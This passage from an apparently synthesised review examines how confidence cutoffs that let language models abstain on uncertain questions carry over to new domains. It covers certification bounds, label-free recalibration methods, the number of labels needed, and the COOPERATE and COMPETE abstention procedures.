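If a 90% guarantee held on these datasets, we would expect at most about three overruns in 27 tests. The learned score came close to that, but the highest probability did not on the smaller model. The 27 tests share questions across runs, so these counts are less reliable than counts from 27 independent tests.

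The two signals ranked answers almost equally well within each dataset. On the smaller model, the area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.229 for the highest probability and 0.228 for the learned score. On the larger model, the highest probability was slightly better, at 0.090 against 0.096, but still exceeded the error budget more often. Saeed and colleagues think one cutoff on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options, a problem that agreement rates share.

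The rule in the last row of the table sets one cutoff for the familiar tasks and another for the two stand-in tasks, then applies the stricter one to every question. It had the fewest overruns on both models. The researchers found this rule while analysing their results and say it needs confirming on other data.

A dataset on which the system answers nothing can't exceed the error budget, which makes the counts look better. In one run that the researchers examined more closely, the system with the learned score answered no bank requests and no financial tweets. Abstaining was sensible, because the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even its 5% most confident choices on those datasets. The problem was MMLU, where the model made confident mistakes. In simulated streams of MMLU questions, the learned score's cutoff gave 27% error at 18% coverage on the smaller model and 16% error at 67%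 coverage on the larger one.

Low error counts are even less informative under a strict budget, because a system can meet it by answering almost no questions. When the researchers tuned on the familiar tasks with a 5% budget, their full system certified no cutoff in five of six runs. It went over budget in none of the 27 tests on either model, but its coverage on the changed datasets was 0% for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger.

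Certifying a new cutoff on the new domain didn't always work. The researchers trained the models further on the bank requests and then certified a new cutoff with 160 labelled requests. The larger model was right on 68% of them, but no cutoff passed, as on TriviaQA. For the financial tweets, a cutoff passed and the larger model answered 7.3% of the questions, about 22 of 300, with 27% of those answers wrong. The true error rate is hard to estimate from so few answers, but the result shows how unreliable a certificate from a small sample can be.

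The advantage of the learned score also depended on the model. On Phi-4-mini, which the researchers did not fine-tune, the cutoff on the highest probability exceeded the error limit in none of nine tests, while the cutoff on the learned score exceeded it in two. In a separate check, the researchers deleted the correct option from familiar questions, so that every remaining answer was wrong. The cutoff on the learned score still let the smaller model answer about 64% of these questions and the larger one about 83%.

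### Stated confidence on two biography and fact benchmarks

The third study, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, is the only one of the three whose main signal needs only the model's text output. Its system splits a long answer into single claims and asks the model to state its confidence in each. If the confidence is below the cutoff, the system removes the claim or makes it vaguer, for example by giving a birth year instead of a full birth date.

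The study sets its cutoff by ranking claims instead of using the Clopper–Pearson bound. For every claim in the tuning answers, the researchers find the lowest cutoff at which the system would produce a correct version, which is zero if the original claim was correct. They sort these values and take the one that covers the desired share of claims. With 999 claims and a 10% error target, that is the 900th from the bottom. The guarantee again requires exchangeability, this time between claims. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from 20 answers are weaker evidence than a thousand separate questions.

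This guarantee limits the share of all claims that end up wrong. That share is also easier to control than the error rate among answered questions, because a removed claim counts as not wrong. The system can avoid an error by removing a claim or by wording it more vaguely.

Cutoffs tuned on LongFact, whose questions span 38 subjects, kept the average error over five models near the targets on FactScore, which asks for biographies. The match was closest for the stricter targets. FactScore was the harder dataset, since the system's average area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.39 there and 0.22 on LongFact. Based on the earlier examples, one would have expected the error to rise well above the targets.

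The signal may be part of the reason. When the study compared signals on FactScore claims with one model, gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, the best score from token probabilities had 0.69, and P(True) had 0.35, which is worse than chance. That comparison concerns ranking within one dataset, so it doesn't show that a cutoff on stated confidence transfers better than one on token probabilities. The similarity of the two benchmarks probably matters at least as much, since Salem and colleagues and Saeed and colleagues changed the number of options, the subject or the kind of task.

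The results also differ less than they first appear to, because the studies report different measures. For the transferred cutoffs, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* gives the average error over all models. Qwen's average error under the changed mix on ARC was also close to the target, at 9.9% against a budget of 10%, even though 47% of the trials were over budget.

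## Setting a new cutoff for a new domain

When an old cutoff no longer fits, the operator has to choose another. Unlabelled questions from the new domain take almost no effort to collect and score, because users send them anyway and the model can do the scoring. Labelling takes more work, since someone has to check each answer. Operators therefore have a good reason to try methods that need only the new questions and their scores.

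### Adjusting without labels

The simplest method is to match the old coverage. If the system answered 80% of the tuning questions, the operator scores a batch of new questions and moves the cutoff until the system answers 80% of those. This assumes that the system should answer the same share of questions in both domains, and that any change in the scores is only a change of scale. When that is true, the method works. In the earlier example, where the model's answers agreed with each other more often without being right more often, matching coverage moves the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.9 and brings the error back from 20.5% to 10.6%.

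Importance weighting reuses the labels from the tuning domain but weights each labelled question by how common its kind is in the new domain relative to the tuning domain. If a kind of question is four times as common in the new domain, each labelled example of it counts four times. The operator then computes the error among answered questions from the weighted counts. This works only if the model is equally likely to answer a given question correctly in both domains, and if every kind of question in the new domain also appears in the tuning domain.

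Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates how accurate a model is in a new domain. The operator uses the labelled tuning questions to find a confidence threshold where the share of questions scoring above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new questions scoring above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy in the new domain. This assumes that the share above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy there. ATC doesn't set a cutoff for abstention, but a low estimate could prompt an operator to get some of the new questions labelled.

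The table shows the results of the three methods on the invented domains A, B and C, where the budget is 12% and the old cutoff of 0.6 gave 80% coverage on the tuning domain. The weights depend only on the three bands of agreement. The ATC threshold also happens to be about 0.6, because the model is right on 79.5% of the tuning questions and 80% of all tuning questions score at least 0.6.

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
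|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at the old cutoff | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Error at the old cutoff | 15.7% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| Error after matching coverage at 80% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| Error at the old cutoff, estimated by weighting | 15.7% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy on all questions, estimated by ATC | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| True accuracy on all questions | 71% | 62% | 88.4% |

In domain A, weighting estimates the error exactly. Each tuning question in the top band counts 0.4 times (200/500) and each in the middle band 1.67 times (500/300), which gives 110 wrong answers out of 700. The operator would see that a cutoff of 0.6 exceeds the error budget and raise it to 0.9. ATC's estimate is also nearly right. Matching coverage increases the error, because restoring 80% coverage means answering 100 of the lowest-scored questions, most of which the system gets wrong.

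In domain C, the results are reversed. With matched coverage, the system answers 500 of the 700 lowest-scored questions, chosen at random here, and the error stays within the budget. The weighting method gives an estimated error of 15%, so the operator would raise the cutoff to 0.9, and the system would answer 10% of the questions when it could have answered all of them. ATC underestimates the accuracy by almost 60 points.

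The model agrees with itself less in domains A and C than in the tuning domain, but the operator should raise the cutoff in A and lower it in C. In domain B, the scores look the same as in the tuning domain, so all three methods leave the cutoff unchanged, which gives an error of 27.5%.

The wording of the questions can contain clues that the confidence scores don't. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a separate model to read 20 unlabelled questions from a domain and predict the main model's accuracy on questions with confidence above each of ten cutoffs. For training, they built 20,000 artificial domains by mixing labelled ones in random proportions, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and computed the true accuracies. They penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. They measured confidence by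 the token probability of the chosen option.

They then tested how often the cutoff reached a target of 90% accuracy on new mixtures. With PaLM2-Large on MMLU, a cutoff computed from all subjects pooled reached the target in 64% of the mixtures, and the predictor's cutoffs did so in 85%. Some of the gain came from stricter cutoffs, which kept 80% of the right answers instead of 88%. A baseline that averaged over subjects instead of over questions reached the target in 78% of the mixtures and kept 84% of the right answers, so reading the 20 questions added less than the first comparison suggests.

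The MMLU mixtures used the same 57 subjects in training and testing, so that experiment mostly tested new proportions of the same subjects. On a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages, Li and colleagues held ten domains out of training and report that the predictor also did well on those. The method needs labels from many related domains, and no one has shown that it works with agreement rates or stated confidence.

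### What unlabelled questions can't show

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves that no method can determine a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the domains differ. Afrin and Shihab prove the similar limit for calibration, mentioned earlier, using a domain in which every question gets the same score. Suppose the answers are right 25% of the time in one version of this domain and 75% of the time in another. The operator sees identical questions and scores in both, so any procedure returns the same corrected probability for both, and that probability is at least 25 points off in one of them. The operator can't reliably choose the right cutoff either. With a 30% error budget, the system should answer everything in the 75% version and nothing in the 25% version, but the operator can't tell which version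 it is in.

A few labels would show how accurate the model is in the new domain, but the size of the change in accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the tuning domain's reliability curve still applies. In the invented example, accuracy is 8.5 points lower in domain A than in the tuning domain and 8.9 points higher in domain C. If the operator uses the tuning domain's curve to turn agreement rates into probabilities, the probabilities are exactly right in domain A, but in domain C they average 53.5% although 88.4% of the answers are right. In the domain with reversed scores that Afrin and Shihab construct, described earlier, the accuracy gap is zero, as it would be if the domain hadn't changed, but the calibration error is 0.5.

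The accuracy gap between domains sets a minimum calibration error when the scores don't change to match it. If the converted scores match overall accuracy in the old domain, their calibration error in the new one is at least the difference between the change in accuracy and the change in the average score. In domain B, accuracy falls by 17.5 points and the average score doesn't change, so the converted scores must be off by at least 17.5 points on average.

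### 1,176 moves between tasks

Afrin and Shihab also measured how well a conversion from stated confidence to probability carries over in practice. They used thirteen models as judges: the eight small open models described earlier, four with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then rated how correct that answer was from 0 to 1. A deployed system has no reference answer, so the results are much better evidence of how the meaning of a stated number changes between tasks than of how well a model knows its own limits.

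The eight domains were school mathematics, exam questions, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, multi-step yes/no questions, summaries, code, and questions about common misconceptions. A move means fitting a conversion on one domain and applying it to another. The eight smaller judges give 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 moves. The other 728 come from the larger judges and from a repeat in which a different small model wrote the answers.

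The size of the accuracy gap poorly predicted whether a conversion would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.55, and 0.09 in the repeat. Computing the gap and the outcome from the same labels would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, so reusing labels can make the gap look much more useful than it is. The Brier score of the raw judgements on 16 labelled questions from the new domain was a more consistent predictor, including in the repeat.

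The table compares ways of fitting the conversion, with results averaged over the 448 moves. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a score by one fitted number, and Platt scaling also adds a second fitted number. The harm rate is the share of moves where the converted scores had a worse Brier score than the raw ones.

| Conversion | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
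| Platt scaling | Old domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling, importance-weighted | Old domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature scaling | Old domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

The contrast that Afrin and Shihab stress, between harm rates of 0.34 and 0.09, changes both the labels and the kind of conversion. New labels alone lower the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling but only from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling, where the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. An operator without new labels could therefore get most of the benefit by using temperature scaling, the simpler conversion. The scores also remain poor with sixteen new labels. The best conversion lowered the average Brier score from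 0.414 to about 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 of a constant guess of 0.5.

Importance weighting changed nothing because its assumptions did not hold. To compute the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old questions from new ones by their wording. The classifier usually separated them perfectly, so no old question resembled the new domain more than the rest, and all of them got nearly the same weight. In a simulated change where the domains did overlap, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as exactly known weights did.

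Platt scaling fitted on the old domain seemed to hurt better judges more, a trend Afrin and Shihab call suggestive. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the Brier score worse in 55% of the moves to a new domain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best raw score (0.232), it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered the average by 0.052 and never made the score worse.

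A better Brier score doesn't guarantee better abstention. As described earlier, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Temperature scaling has no effect on abstention at that cutoff because it leaves 0.5 unchanged, so fitting it on the 16 labels that gave the best Brier score would not have changed any decision.

Afrin and Shihab set the cost of a refusal at 0.5 and report that the average cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728 with the conversion. Refusing every question would have cost 0.5, so the cutoff didn't help even with the raw scores. The 0.728 figure is hard to explain. Under Chow's rule, a refusal cost of 0.5 gives a cutoff of 0.5 only if a wrong answer costs 1, and then the average cost at 37% coverage can't exceed 0.685. The loss of coverage doesn't depend on the costs chosen, so it is the safer result to rely on.

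They also built a statistical test that can show an old conversion is unfit for a new domain. With 16 labels per domain, its margin of error was larger than any plausible accuracy gap, so it never rejected a conversion. Reducing the margin to five points would take 1,266 labels per domain. In simulations with 1,024 labels, the test rejected 13% of the conversions whose calibration error was too high. When labels are scarce, it is far better to refit the conversion on 16 of them than to test the old one.

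The researchers had only 40 questions per domain and tested each conversion on 24 of them, so one answer changes accuracy by about four percentage points. They repeated the analysis with ten random splits. Temperature scaling on new labels was best or tied for best every time, with a harm rate of at most 0.16. Results for individual moves between tasks are still too noisy to show which pairs are safe.

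When asked for their confidence, some judges often replied without a number, 21% of the time in the worst case, and the researchers scored those replies 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system therefore accepts every answer for which it got no stated confidence. The overall share of replies without a number ranged from 2% to 11% across prompts that had the same meaning but different wording.

### How many labels a cutoff takes

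Suppose an operator fixes a cutoff in advance, perhaps the old one, and wants 90% confidence that its error in the new domain is within a budget B. The fewest labels suffice when every checked answer is right. For that case, the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section gives the number of answers n, with δ, the accepted risk of being wrong, set at 0.1:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − B)

For a 10% budget, ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 is 21.9, so 22 answers without an error are enough. A 5% budget takes 45.

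Only answered questions count toward the sample needed to check a cutoff. If the system answers 30% of the new domain's questions, a random labelled set has to contain about 73 questions to include 22 answered ones, and 150 to include the 45 needed for the 5% budget. Scoring requires no labels, so the operator can score all 73 questions first and then check only the 22 answers that reach the cutoff. Labels for the other 51 are useful only for deciding whether the cutoff could be lower.

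Each error adds to the number of answers needed. The table assumes 90% confidence and 30% coverage.

| Errors among the answers | 10% budget: answers | 10% budget: random labelled questions | 5% budget: answers | 5% budget: random labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 73 | 45 | 150 |
| 1 | 38 | 127 | 77 | 257 |
| 2 | 52 | 173 | 105 | 350 |
| 3 | 65 | 217 | 132 | 440 |

These are minimums, and a good cutoff often fails the smallest test. If the true error rate is 5%, half the 10% limit, the chance of getting 22 right answers in a row is only 32%. With 65 answers and up to three errors allowed, the chance of passing is 59%. The operator also has to choose the row before looking at the labels. Someone who starts with 22 answers, finds an error, and goes on to 38 and then 52 gets several chances to pass, which raises the risk of approving a bad cutoff above 10%.

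Trying several cutoffs raises that risk in the same way, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. The standard correction divides the risk by the number of cutoffs, K:

n ≥ ln(δ/K) / ln(1 − B)

This correction raises the 22 answers needed for a 10% budget to 44 with ten cutoffs and 66 with a hundred. For a 5% budget, it raises the 45 answers to 90 and 135, respectively. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring cutoffs share most of their answers, so their lucky results tend to coincide. Testing cutoffs from strictest to loosest, as Saeed and colleagues did, avoids dividing the risk among them but can stop too early. Alternatively, the operator can choose a cutoff on one set of labels and test only that cutoff on another. Afrin and Shihab give the same advice for their own test, which requires candidate cutoffs to come from separate data or from a list fixed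 beforehand.

Text-only scores have an advantage here because they take so few values that an operator never has to correct for testing a hundred cutoffs. But the 16 labels that were enough to improve calibration are too few to certify a cutoff. Even if all 16 were for answered questions and every answer was right, the 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 13.4%.

### A separate cutoff for each dataset

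An operator with several hundred labels can tune a new cutoff. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, measured how much this helps when the signal comes from the model's internal activations. The task was to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They took the model's average activations on unanswerable questions and subtracted its average on answerable ones to get a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations point in that direction, and the system declines to answer when the score is above a cutoff. An operator who sees only text can't compute this score, but still has to choose between keeping the old cutoff and setting a new one.

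The experiments used two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA (documents written for the test and absent from the web), Natural Questions, and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts). For each pair of datasets, the direction came from one, and its original cutoff was compared with a cutoff reset on 800 labelled questions from the other, half of them unanswerable. Resetting the cutoff raised macro-average F1 by 2.7 to 23.7 percentage points, depending on the test dataset. This score balances missed cases against false alarms for both answerable and unanswerable questions.

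The upper end of that range is doubtful, because the detailed tables in the same paper give at most about 17 points. For Llama's move from Natural Questions to MuSiQue, the tables list a score of 58 after the reset. A score of about 77 would match the upper end of the range, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

The table shows two of Llama's moves. The last two columns come from the published rates, with half the questions unanswerable.

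| Move | Cutoff | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Coverage | Unanswerable among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to MuSiQue | Old | 16% | 98% | 9% | 11% |
| SQuAD to MuSiQue | Reset | 77% | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| MuSiQue to SQuAD | Old | 100% | 19% | 91% | 45% |
| MuSiQue to SQuAD | Reset | 87% | 78% | 54% | 20% |

When the old cutoff is moved between the same two datasets, it is far too strict in one direction and far too loose in the other. After the cutoff is reset, the signal works about equally well in both directions, which supports the claim by Lavi and colleagues that the signal was sound and the cutoff was wrong.

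For an operator with an error budget, though, the first reset is a mixed result, because it raised coverage from 9% to 50% but also doubled the share of unanswerable questions among those answered. The researchers picked each cutoff to balance the two kinds of mistake, and a rule based on an error budget would have given a stricter one. How much new labels help therefore depends on how well the rule for using them fits the operator's goal.

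Resetting the cutoff also helped on questions that were unanswerable for other reasons. On SelfAware, which includes subjective and philosophical questions, F1 scores rose from 46–57 to 71–79. On CREPE, whose questions rest on false assumptions, they rose from 36–46 to about 60, which is still poor, so the signal itself was weak there.

### Procedures without a numerical cutoff

In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed two procedures that work with text alone and need no tuning questions or score cutoff.

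In COOPERATE, the model proposes an answer, reviewers comment on it, and a judge model reads the comments and marks the answer true or false. The system abstains if the judge marks the answer false. The reviewers can be other language models, or the same model can write three short passages about the question, covering factual, common-sense and mathematical knowledge, and use each one to review its answer.

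In COMPETE, a model writes a passage supporting a different answer, and the system asks the question again with that passage in front of it. It does this for three alternative answers and abstains if the original answer changes in most of the trials. The idea is that a model gives up an answer more easily when it is unsure of it. The majority vote is still a threshold, but it is fixed in advance and is the same for every domain.

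Feng and colleagues compared the two new procedures with eleven existing methods, using Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model). The four tasks were MMLU (exam questions), Knowledge Crosswords (filling gaps in a set of linked facts), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and Propaganda (naming the tactic a news article uses). In nine of the twelve combinations of model and task, one of the new procedures had the highest accuracy on answered questions, with an average gain of 10.1% over the best existing method.

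The existing methods included both text-only signals, agreement rate over five samples and stated confidence. Each used a cutoff tuned on held-out questions from the same task. The table gives ChatGPT's coverage and its error among answered questions. The coverage figures are derived from the published scores, and COOPERATE is the version in which the model reviews itself.

| Method | MMLU | Knowledge Crosswords | HellaSwag | Propaganda |
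|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, tuned cutoff | 80%, error 23% | 79%, error 36% | 73%, error 25% | 79%, error 60% |
| Stated confidence, tuned cutoff | 99%, error 31% | 100%, error 40% | 100%, error 33% | 13%, error 56% |
| COOPERATE | 64%, error 16% | 30%, error 21% | 46%, error 12% | 19%, error 32% |
| COMPETE | 34%, error 5% | 5%, error 13% | 20%, error 6% | 18%, error 39% |

The new procedures have lower error but also lower coverage, so the comparison doesn't show that they are better at identifying wrong answers. If abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly counts as a mistake, COMPETE made the correct decision on 60% of the MMLU questions and the agreement cutoff did on 74%. The tuning rule also weighted wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions equally, and a stricter rule would have lowered the error of the older methods. Stated confidence did badly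 here because its values barely vary. On three tasks, the best cutoff found in tuning accepted nearly every answer.

The error still varied across domains without a tuned cutoff. COMPETE's error with ChatGPT was 5% on MMLU and 39% on Propaganda, so an operator could not have used the first figure to predict the second. COMPETE and COOPERATE both also take more than one request per question. Self-reviewing COOPERATE takes eight, compared with six for the agreement rate over five samples.

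Feng and colleagues justify the procedures partly by arguing that methods that rely on held-out questions do worse in other domains. They measured this only for instruction tuning, in which they trained a model to answer the questions it got right and decline the others. When they trained on one dataset or model and tested on another, the share of correct decisions fell by as much as 33.8%. Instruction tuning changes the model and involves no cutoff on a score, so this result doesn't show what happens to a cutoff on agreement or stated confidence. They never applied such a cutoff to another task.

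They also say that the new procedures can't have this problem because they use no held-out set. The procedures do avoid tuning on another domain, but how often they decide correctly still depends on the subject. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, COMPETE with Mistral-7B made the correct decision between 25% and 87.5% of the time.
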